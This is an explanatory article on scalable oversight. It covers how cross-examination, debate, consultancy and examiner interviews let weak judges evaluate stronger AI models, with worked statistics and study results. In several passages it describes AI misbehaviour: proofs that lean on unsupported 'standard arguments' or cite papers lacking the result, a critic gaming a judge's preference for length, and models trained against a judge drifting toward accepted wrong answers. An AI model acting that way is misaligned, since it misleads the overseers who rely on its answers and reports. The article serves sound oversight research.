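# Cross-examination and debate between AI models as ways to evaluate them

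## Why a limited judge needs a second model

Cross-examination and debate between AI models are methods for deciding whether a model's answer is right when the judge, a person or a weaker model, cannot check it alone. A second model helps by questioning the first, criticising its answer, or arguing for a different one. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, in what order, and what the judge sees and decides. Both methods are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or check themselves.

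In June 2026, for example, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 proofs by four AI systems. This was the second round of First Proof, which gives AI systems research problems whose human solutions are still unpublished. A proof could be up to twelve pages long, and two or three specialists read each one. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that the systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones. In some proofs they asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and in others they cited papers that did not contain the result.

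How well an AI-written proof reads tells a grader little about whether it is correct. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the correct proofs were so strange that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Ordinary review of a proof takes half a year or more, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Developers also have trouble judging their own models' proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the project's first round, OpenAI explained that it had believed one of its proofs was likely correct but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

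Even when models improve, someone still has to find their errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the best system in the third round, in October 2026, passed nine out of ten problems, and someone still had to find the one it failed. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that writes a hundred papers a day, one of them wrong. Someone reading those papers would spend every day confirming correct work and might still miss the wrong one.

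### One flaw or the whole proof

A grader must be satisfied with every step of a proof to accept it, but can reject it after finding one bad step that the argument depends on. If a proof has 200 steps and the grader needs five minutes for each, the full check takes nearly seventeen hours. If someone points to step 137 and explains why it fails, the grader only has to check that step and whatever it depends on, which might take half an hour.

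Checking a single line can settle some disputes about a proof, but not all of them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results that an internal model had proved. An early audit alleged that one proof had a condition backwards, requiring success where the argument needed failure. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that the auditors withdrew the objection after a look at the typeset formula. A bar over one symbol, which marked failure, had vanished when software extracted the text from the PDF. For another of the ten proofs, one reviewer found the analytic passages too compressed to check and asked for major revision, but offered no counterexample. A second reviewer asked only for minor revision, and no single line of the proof could settle their disagreement.

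A flaw is easiest to judge when a critique computes a counterexample. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, a research group, a model wrote a program for a programming contest using a formula it had guessed and tested on one sample. The judge gave the wrong program a 59% chance of being right after a critique that found no counterexample, and a zero chance after a critique that worked out a case where the formula failed. Such a counterexample is a witness of error, a short piece of evidence that shows an answer is wrong and that the judge can check on its own.

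The asymmetry has limits, because finding a counterexample may be far harder than checking it. On another of the group's problems, even the strongest critiques never found one. A failed objection also does not show that the proof is correct. When the auditors withdrew their complaint about the missing bar, they knew only that one formula was sound, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that failure to find an error is not verification.

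### Questions, critiques and opposing arguments

In cross-examination, an examiner model questions the model under test, the examinee, and the judge may only need to compare the answers. If the examinee says a person died in 1850 and later says the same person signed a treaty in 1852, the judge can tell that at least one statement is false without knowing any history. But the judge can't tell from the contradiction which statement is false, and a model whose false answers are consistent with each other will pass.

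A critique names a specific flaw in an answer, and the model that produces it is the critic. The judge still has to check whether the flaw is real, because critics sometimes allege flaws that do not exist, but checking takes less work than finding the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore puts a condition on the judge as well as on the critic, which is that the judge must verify a critique's claim and not just summarise it.

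In a debate, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. The hope is that an opponent who knows as much as the claimant will refute a false claim, an idea made precise by theory borrowed from interactive proofs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying assumption that lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Where this assumption fails, the judge hears two persuasive arguments and may choose the wrong one.

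### How to test a protocol

To test whether a protocol helps a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers usually pick questions that are hard for the judge but whose answers they already know. They withhold the answers from the judge, run the protocol, and count how often the verdict is correct. Researchers call this sandwiching. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that if a protocol lifts non-experts to the level of experts today, that is some evidence that it could lift experts above their own level later. This is an extrapolation that no experiment with known answers can confirm.

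The judge also has to lack something the other models have. With an information gap, the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters read the story, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked were verbatim. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost useless. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks of this kind in mathematics, logic and science. In one pairing, Elasky and colleagues used a debater that could solve 62.5% of a set of visual puzzles alone and a judge that could solve 12.5%.

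Debate that overcomes a gap in information between debater and judge may not overcome a gap in ability. When the judge cannot see the story, a debater can win by quoting the sentence that decides the question, so the judge may do better only because it has received that evidence. When the judge already has all the evidence, any improvement has to come from better checking. The worry about superhuman systems is mostly about the gap in ability, although a model that has read a vast archive its user has not would create both gaps.

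Ground truth can itself be scarce. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test built from the 39 First Proof solutions by leaving out one system whose proofs were full of errors, then keeping only proofs on which the referees agreed. This left sixteen proofs, thirteen flawed and three correct. The questions for which a judge most needs help often have the least dependable answer key, which is why so many experiments use exam questions, puzzles and programs that a computer can test.

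### Why the baseline matters

A judge who is right 70% of the time with a protocol may be just as accurate without it, so the result is compared with the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no help. This baseline is easy to beat in experiments with an information gap, because the judge has to answer questions about a text it has never seen. Kenton and colleagues therefore also measured the judge's accuracy with the text. If the judge's accuracy with a protocol falls between these two baselines, the protocol has transmitted some of the missing information, but not all.

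Consultancy is the other common comparison. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced this setup and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. The even split also means that a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Consultancy is also close to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

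However, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the even split makes the baseline easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that earlier experiments found judges agree more often with stronger consultants, so assigning those consultants wrong answers lowers accuracy further. The alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it believes.

Suppose that on 100 two-option questions, the judge alone gets 60 right, the stronger model alone gets 80, and the judge gets 70 after a debate. If the judge always accepts the answer a consultant argues for, it gets 50 right with assigned consultancy and 80 with open consultancy. Debate is then ten points better than no help and twenty points better than assigned consultancy, but ten points worse than open consultancy, which here amounts to trusting the stronger model. So the claim that debate "beats consultancy"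 means little unless the reader knows which kind was used.

Even if debate beats consultancy in a fair comparison, the reason is unclear, because in a debate the judge hears both sides and each side can also answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two effects with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer, but each case is written without seeing the other. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the rebuttals did not improve the judge's accuracy.

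### Evaluation and training

All of this concerns evaluation, which here means whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Debate began in 2018 as a proposed training method in which models practise against each other and the judge's verdict is their reward. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) makes the same distinction between a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and a check that catches a model when it says something false.

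A judge's good results in evaluation may not hold during training, because training changes the answers it has to assess. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A model rewarded for each acceptance will drift towards whatever the accepted wrong answers have in common, perhaps length or a confident tone, and the 20% figure will soon be out of date.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, using the known answers only for measurement. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. Training a critic alongside the solver held this off, but in preliminary runs the critic exploited the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limits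 of up to 150 words on the critiques restored the balance, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain itself.

Arcadia Alignment notes that a model's answers can also improve under training even if the judge's accuracy does not. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones is nearly useless for judging a single answer. But over many thousands of attempts, right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, which may be enough to teach the model something if it does not learn to exploit the judge first.

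### Accuracy, F1 and ratings

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. With two options and an even split, guessing gives 50%. Small samples make measured accuracy less precise. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each task, and at that size an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way.

Accuracy misleads when most answers are of one kind. Imagine 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a judge who gives these verdicts:

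| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 66 | 14 |
| 20 wrong answers | 6 | 14 |

The judge is right 80 times, so accuracy is 80%. A judge who accepted everything without reading would also score 80%.

Precision and recall distinguish the two judges. Precision for wrong answers is the share of rejections that were deserved, 14 of 28, or 0.50. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge caught, 14 of 20, or 0.70. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.58, and it is high only when both are high. The same calculation for correct answers gives a precision of 66/72, a recall of 66/80 and an F1 of 0.87. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.73. For the judge who accepts everything, F1 is 0.89 on correct answers and, by convention, zero on wrong ones, so macro-F1 falls to 0.44. Elasky and colleagues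 report macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever they hear, and that habit can raise accuracy.

Some benchmarks have no verdict of "correct" to count, only wins and losses between models. The Bradley-Terry model turns these into ratings. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference alone, through the logistic function:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

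A model wins 50% of its debates against an equally strong opponent and 73% when its strength is higher by 1. If model A beats model B in 75 of 100 debates, the best-fitting strengths differ by the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1. If B beats C just as often, A leads C by about 2.2, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if they have never debated each other. Elo ratings, used in chess, are the same idea on another scale, where a difference of 1 in strength equals about 174 points and A leads B by about 191.

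The prediction for A against C holds only if a single number can describe a debater's strength. If debaters have different styles, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, and no set of ratings would fit those results. A rating also depends on the judge. If the judge likes long speeches, the model that talks the most may get a high rating.

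## Questioning a model until it contradicts itself

The simplest use of a second model is to have it ask questions. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model questions an examinee model about a factual claim, then judges whether the claim is true without consulting an encyclopedia or search engine. The examiner checks one claim at a time, unlike examiner models that interview another model to grade its general ability.

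The method assumes that a model's false claims tend to contradict its other statements. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explain why this might be so. A model puts most of its probability on an answer it knows, but spreads it over several plausible answers when it doesn't know, so rewording the question may bring out a different guess. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) found that when they added expressions of uncertainty to their prompts, factual answers mostly stayed the same and false ones often changed.

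### The three stages

In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. In the first stage, setup, the examiner receives a prompt containing the claim and instructions to write questions. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has anything to do with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, and that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia are also connected with marriage.

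In the second stage, the examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions until it has none left or the exchange reaches five turns. In this example, it asks about Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirms that he is considered the god of marriage. In the third stage, the examiner must call the claim correct or incorrect. It chooses incorrect because Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess.

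The examiner needed no knowledge of mythology for this, but it needed some judgement, because the examinee had also called Hera the goddess of marriage and a more lenient examiner might have let the claim pass. The wording of the prompt may matter too. The GPT-3 prompt told the examiner to imagine proving the claim wrong, while the ChatGPT prompt asked it to verify the claim.

### The 2023 results

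Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 random questions from each of four sets: LAMA (facts, often as sentences with a blank to fill), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real users' queries) and PopQA (facts, many about obscure people and things). The models examined were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B, all long obsolete. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examined themselves, with separate prompts for examiner and examinee. ChatGPT also examined LLaMA, because LLaMA followed instructions too poorly to be an examiner.

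"LM vs LM" compared cross-examination with four checks that needed less computation. The first asked the model whether it was sure of its claim, and the second told it to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The third also showed it examples of questions it should answer that way, and the fourth used the probability the model had assigned to its answer. Only the first two could be used with ChatGPT. A majority-vote variant of cross-examination ran three examinations and rejected the claim if at least two of them did.

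The table gives F1 for detecting false claims, on a scale of 0 to 100, with ChatGPT in both roles.

| | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 38.6 | 29.2 | 43.3 | 49.1 |
| "I don't know" | 50.7 | 56.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 |
| One examination | 77.2 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| Majority of three | 80.8 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| No follow-up questions | 75.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 77.4 |

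Three of these scores differ from the published ones because the published scores do not follow from the precision and recall printed beside them. The paper gives 63.9 for "Are you sure?" on PopQA, and 76.7 and 77.7 for one examination on LAMA and Natural Questions. A fourth error is in the GPT-3 results, where one of the checks that use less compute is listed at 60.1 on TriviaQA instead of 58.3. None of these errors changes the ranking.

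Most of the advantage is in recall. When asked if it was sure, ChatGPT expressed doubt about only 18% to 36% of its false claims. One examination caught 71% to 77% of them, and the majority vote caught 76% to 84%. For the other two examinees, the majority vote also beat every check that needed less computation, with F1 scores between 76 and 83.

Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with a large share of this, and point out that GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. However, 78.0 is the score for a majority vote of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The three examinations differ because the examiner samples different follow-up questions, so without follow-ups there would be little to vote on. It is therefore fairer to compare a single examination with and without follow-ups. Across the three pairs of models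 and four question sets, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points to a single examination, and voting added a further 3.3 to 9.5.

A claim counted as rejected if the examiner never called it correct or incorrect, which happened in 14.8% of ChatGPT's examinations of itself. The published precision and recall imply that, with one examination per claim, the examiner rejected about a third of all claims. If both figures describe the same runs, the examiner had reached no conclusion in more than two in five rejections.

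The researchers also made a "Falsehoods" set by telling GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer the questions wrongly. One resulting claim was that Thomas Edison demonstrated the first modern electric battery. With the majority vote, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its falsehoods and GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99%. An examiner that rejected everything would score 100% on this set. Invented falsehoods are also probably easier to catch than real mistakes, because a model told to answer wrongly often has the right answer available and gives it when questioned. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 rejected 98.5% of the invented falsehoods but only 72.1% of its real errors.

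### How many accepted claims are false

F1 does not measure how far a user can trust a claim that has passed. ChatGPT answered 45.6% of the PopQA questions correctly, so 1,000 claims would include 456 true ones and 544 false ones. The majority vote had a recall of 84.0%, so it would catch 457 of the false claims. Its precision was 87.0%, so it would reject about 525 claims in total, 68 of them true.

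| | Examiner accepts | Examiner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 456 true claims | 388 | 68 |
| 544 false claims | 87 | 457 |

Of the 475 accepted claims, 87 are false, or 18%. That is far better than the 54% among unexamined claims, but someone who relied on every accepted claim would still be wrong almost one time in five. After one examination instead of three, it would be one time in four. The counts agree with a separate table in the paper, according to which 81.7% of accepted PopQA claims were correct. (The same check fails for Natural Questions, where the counts imply 80% and the paper reports 85%.)

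The share of accepted claims that are false depends heavily on how often the examinee answers correctly. ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and the majority vote caught 80.8% of its false claims, a slightly smaller share than on PopQA. Still, fewer than 6% of the accepted claims were false, because ChatGPT made fewer false claims on TriviaQA.

### Cross-examining an explanation

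An examiner can ask more questions about an explanation than about a bare claim. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) questions a model about the reasons it gave for its answer to a multiple-choice question. In the paper's example, the model is asked who is giving at a charity dinner, a Jewish person donating items for auction or a Sikh person handing out flyers. The model explains that the Jewish person is giving because they are donating items, but then picks the Sikh person.

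The system first breaks the question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Jewish person, was, donating items). It then looks for four patterns, in order of priority:

- A path links a triple from the question to one from the explanation that begins where the first ends. Here (Jewish person, was, donating items) leads to (donating items, is, giving items).
- A branch is a pair of triples about the same answer option, one from the question and one from the explanation.
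- An explanation statement is a single triple from the explanation.
- A question statement is a single triple from the question.

A language model turns each pattern into a yes/no question, and the system works out which answer would fit the explanation. The path above becomes a question about whether donating items implies that the Jewish person is giving items, and the expected answer is yes. Finally, the judge compares the tested model's reply with the expected answer and counts a mismatch as an inconsistency. This comparison is simple because both answers are yes or no, but the result is reliable only if the expected answer is right.

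Villa and colleagues tested the questions on 20 explanations by one model, Flan-UL2. Three annotators scored each question from 0 to 4, giving a 4 to clear yes/no questions that could expose a contradiction and had the right expected answer. At least two annotators gave a 4 to 45.0% of the questions from the best version of the system, and to 38.3% of those a language model wrote without triples. The target was two questions per explanation for the system and three for the plain language model, so the percentages amount to 18 questions out of 40 and 23 out of 60. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the plain model produced more top-scoring questions in total.

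The system's advantage is that it produced fewer bad questions. It failed to produce a usable question or expected answer 30.0% of the time, but software can detect these failures and discard them. Among the remaining questions, 64% got full marks, compared with 41% for the plain language model. These scores measure the quality of the questions, and the experiment did not count how many real inconsistencies the questions exposed. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent explanation may not be the real reason for the answer.

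### Consistent errors and badly defended truths

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned many false facts that are consistent with one another.

In one of their examples, the examiner missed a contradiction. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning it said that the solid has eight faces, twelve edges and eight vertices, and the examiner accepted the claim. These numbers can't all be right. By Euler's formula, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 in any convex solid with flat faces, but 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. The examiner did not apply the formula.

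The examiner can also reject a true claim because the examinee answers its questions wrongly. For example, GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting CP, the club he had just left, and added that official documents confirmed this. The examiner rejected the original claim. The examinee had given wrong answers in about 45% of the sampled cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. So when a later answer contradicts a claim, the answer may be the false one.

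When one model plays both roles, the examiner is likely to share the examinee's mistakes and accept its wrong answers as plausible. Cohen and colleagues chose this arrangement partly so that the examiner could not succeed by having more knowledge than the examinee. ChatGPT did have more knowledge than LLaMA, so when it examined LLaMA, it could have rejected some claims regardless of LLaMA's answers. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's judgments of LLaMA's claims without questioning, so their results for this pair cannot show how much the questions helped and how much ChatGPT's greater knowledge did.

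A model's answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) points out that consistency checks are a poor fit for questions with several valid answers. For example, a model asked twice to name a Dickens novel could correctly give a different one each time.

### Errors that do not go away

The 2023 figures come from models that made many inconsistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how errors change as models grow. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeating a question therefore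 exposes a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on both kinds of error. One was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In Scientific American, Jannik Kossen, who helped develop the method, compared it to noticing that a person tells inconsistent stories. It targets arbitrary errors, not those caused by incorrect training data or faulty reasoning.

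The score in these tests was the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and two question sets, its scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

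Cross-examination could do better than this, because the examiner asks different questions instead of repeating the first one. A model might give the same wrong birth year fifteen times and still contradict it when asked how old the person was at their wedding. Tan and colleagues did not test follow-up questions, so we don't know how many of these errors an examiner would catch. But it seems unwise to expect the same recall with newer models as in 2023.

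Asking a model the same question in the same way is also a weak check because the model tends to repeat its answer even when that answer is wrong. *EVADE* (2026), a system for answering questions about medical images, therefore compares answers based on two different views of an image. If the answers differ, the system can decline to answer.

### Bringing in a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Xue and colleagues measured how much a second model could add. They first estimated the highest score possible using only the agreement among one model's own answers, by training a neural network to use that agreement as fully as it could. The best existing methods already came close to that score. Adding a second model's answers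 raised the ceiling, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

To save computing, Xue and colleagues consult the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately with each other. This kept 95% of the improvement with 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to the second model. But the procedure accepts the first model's answers unchecked when they agree strongly, so the second model can't catch the errors that Tan and colleagues describe.

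Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, replaced the open-ended interview with a fixed procedure. Their system, CONFACTCHECK, picks key facts from a text, such as names and dates, and writes a question about each. The model that wrote the text, or a different one, answers the questions, and a separate model compares the answers with the text. If the text says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, and the new answer is 1978, 1986 and 2022, the system flags the dates. For facts that match, it checks whether the answering model assigned its new answer a clearly higher probability than the alternatives.

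Gupta and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with four sets of questions and texts. The strongest competing method was a version of SelfCheckGPT, which has the model answer again and checks whether the new answers support the first. CONFACTCHECK had the best score in three of the eight comparisons, tied in one and came second in four, so asking targeted questions was not clearly more accurate than comparing repeated answers. They mention Cohen and colleagues' method but did not run it, so the two methods have no scores on the same test.

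Later work has mostly treated questioning as one of several ways to detect errors from a model's text alone. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, sorts them into those that ask a model for its confidence and those that compare repeated answers. *CHORD* (2026) uses an older form of questioning as a baseline, InterrogateLLM, which gives the model its answer and asks what the question was. The method treats the answer as suspect if the reconstructed question differs from the original.

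Questions can also check one text against another, which avoids relying on a model's memory. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) has a model write yes/no questions whose answer is yes according to one text, then answer them using only that text's source or translation. A "no" suggests a contradiction, and "I don't know" suggests that the second text lacks something in the first. A widely repeated falsehood would pass only if both texts contained it, but the method can't check the many factual claims that come without a source.

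## Examiner models that interview the model under test

An examiner model can also test another model's knowledge of a whole subject, much as a teacher does in an oral exam. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions, and a model can score well on one because the questions and answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. A single answer also doesn't show whether the model can explain it or correct a mistake. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tried to address both problems in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* by turning existing tests into interviews. The tests included MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and DepthQA, a set of science and technology questions with written reference solutions.

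### The steps of an interview

The examiner starts by rewriting the question. For MATH questions, it replaces numbers with unknowns, so a cake recipe that needs 1.5 cups of flour becomes one that needs y cups. For DepthQA, it writes a new question that the same reference solution answers. All examinees get the same rewritten questions.

The examinee answers, and the examiner grades the answer against the reference solution. If a mathematics answer is wrong, the examiner classifies the error as a missing concept, a misread question or a calculation mistake. It then gives feedback, and the examinee tries again. The examiner is instructed in its prompt not to reveal the answer, but to make its hints more specific with each attempt.

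The examiner then asks follow-up questions, which in mathematics ask the examinee to justify its reasoning after a correct answer and look for the source of the misunderstanding after a failure. In DepthQA, the examiner asks about facts in the reference solution that the answer left out. The interviews end in a report that gives the examinee's accuracy at each attempt, its common errors, and a summary of its strengths and weaknesses. In a report on its own mathematics, for example, GPT-4o described strong algebra and trouble with geometric properties.

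### One question from start to finish

In one DepthQA interview, GPT-4o examined Llama 3.1 70B on when a forward or backward difference is preferable to a central difference for estimating the slope of a curve from values at separate points. A forward difference uses the current point and the next one, a backward difference uses the current point and the previous one, and a central difference uses the points on either side.

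Llama listed seven cases, including the ends of the curve, unevenly spaced points, noisy data and fluid simulations. GPT-4o asked for more detail on four of them, including how the central difference might amplify noise, and Llama explained all four at length. GPT-4o then asked it to cut the repetition and consider whether computational efficiency mattered much. In its third answer, which was shorter, Llama called efficiency a secondary concern, and GPT-4o accepted the answer. As a follow-up, GPT-4o asked which formula to use at each end of the curve, and Llama correctly chose the forward difference at the start and the backward difference at the end.

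However, the answer that GPT-4o accepted was wrong about noise. Suppose the points are a distance h apart and each value has a random error of typical size σ. The forward difference divides the gap between two values by h, which gives an error of about 1.4σ/h. The central difference divides by 2h, because its points are twice as far apart, which halves the error to about 0.7σ/h. Llama claimed the opposite, and GPT-4o's request for an explanation had encouraged the mistake. Llama also wrote that backward differences reduce artificial blurring in fluid simulations, but they increase it. GPT-4o did not object to either claim.

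### How scores change with feedback

The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that each model solved, with GPT-4o as the examiner. The first column is for the original questions with no interview.

| | Original question | Rewritten question | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
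| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 14.0 | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |

With feedback, Llama 3.1 70B overtook Qwen, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from fourth place to last. But feedback can only raise a model's score, because the examiner asks for another attempt only when an answer is wrong.

Some of the improvement may also come from restoring information that the examiner removed when it rewrote the problems. Its prompt told it to remove information needed to solve the problem. One problem lost all four of its numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B guessed 1 for each of the three unknowns. By the end of the exchange, Llama was using the original numbers, which it had either received in the feedback or remembered from training.

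The gains do not depend entirely on the examiner rewriting the problems. On 316 reasoning problems that it did not rewrite, two rounds of feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 75.3% to 85.8% and GPT-3.5's from 46.7% to 71.7%. Kim and colleagues did not test how much the models would have improved by trying again without feedback.

### Models that have seen the test

To study contamination, Kim and colleagues trained several versions of two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr. Some versions were trained on the MATH test and others were not. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

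| | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, test not seen | 8 | 5 |
| OLMoE, test seen | 73 | 11 |
| Zephyr, test not seen | 8 | 2 |
| Zephyr, test seen | 47 | 11 |

(The paper prints 69 and 12 for the OLMoE versions that saw the test and 42 for Zephyr on the original questions, but these do not match the individual scores.)

Rewriting cut the advantage of having seen the test from 65 points to 6 for OLMoE and from 39 to 9 for Zephyr, but the contaminated versions still scored at least twice as high as the uncontaminated ones. The comparison tested only the rewriting, so it doesn't show the effect of feedback or follow-ups.

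On DepthQA, OLMoE's advantage fell from 25 points on the original questions to 3 on the new ones, but Zephyr's rose from 2 to 5. A model that has memorised a reference solution can presumably use it for any question the solution answers.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, left the original question unchanged and relied on the conversation to expose memorised answers. One model asks up to five rounds of questions about the examinee's answer, and a separate model grades each reply from 1 to 4. They trained three versions of Llama 2 7B and tested them on school science questions:

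| | Accuracy on the fixed test (%) | KIEval score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Test not seen | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Test seen in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Test seen in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 |

Here the versions that had seen the test did worse in conversation than the one that had not. They tended to wander off topic and repeat themselves, so their training may have made them worse at conversation in general. It is unclear how a model would score if it had memorised the test but could still converse well.

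### What the examiner grades against

Kim and colleagues gave their examiner the answers, so it can test how well a model knows established material but cannot grade an answer that nobody can check. Bai, Ying and colleagues had earlier used an examiner without reference answers in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023). They first had GPT-4 grade answers to other people's questions, and 18 of its 100 judgments were wrong. They then had GPT-4 write 10,000 questions of its own in 1,000 subject areas, and told it to ask only about things it understood well. Human experts checked GPT-4's answers to 100 of these questions and found them all correct.

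The examiner, GPT-4, asked follow-ups only about answers it had judged correct. LLaMA-65B got full marks on 53% of its follow-ups, which suggests that it gave many correct answers with little understanding. But the questions did little to distinguish the better models. In the first round, ChatGPT got full marks 99.3% of the time and the much weaker Vicuna-13B 96.5%. Because GPT-4 asked only about what it knew, the test could not show whether a model knew things that GPT-4 did not.

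KIEval needs reference answers at the start, partly to select questions that the examiner models can answer correctly. It has none for the follow-up questions, where the grader relies on its own knowledge.

Later examiner agents also differ in the material they need. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark with known answers and writes further questions from a collection of reference texts. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) gives the examiner a complete solution to each programming task. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meetings. Its agents write the questions from a transcript, so they need no prepared answers.

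*PQR* (2026) generates customer queries that are likely to make a shopping assistant fail. Three models then grade the assistant's replies against written criteria, and the majority decides. This grading works for qualities such as helpfulness, but if all three models share a false belief, they will all accept an answer that repeats it.

### Different questions for different models

An examiner adapts its questions to the model it interviews, so two models rarely get the same set. Kim and colleagues reply that the follow-ups are meant to explain a model's behaviour, and that models should be compared on the shared opening questions. In their results, GPT-3.5 answered 56% of the follow-ups correctly after failing a MATH problem, while GPT-4o answered only 17%. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is better at maths, because each model was questioned about its own failures, and GPT-4o probably failed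 on harder problems.

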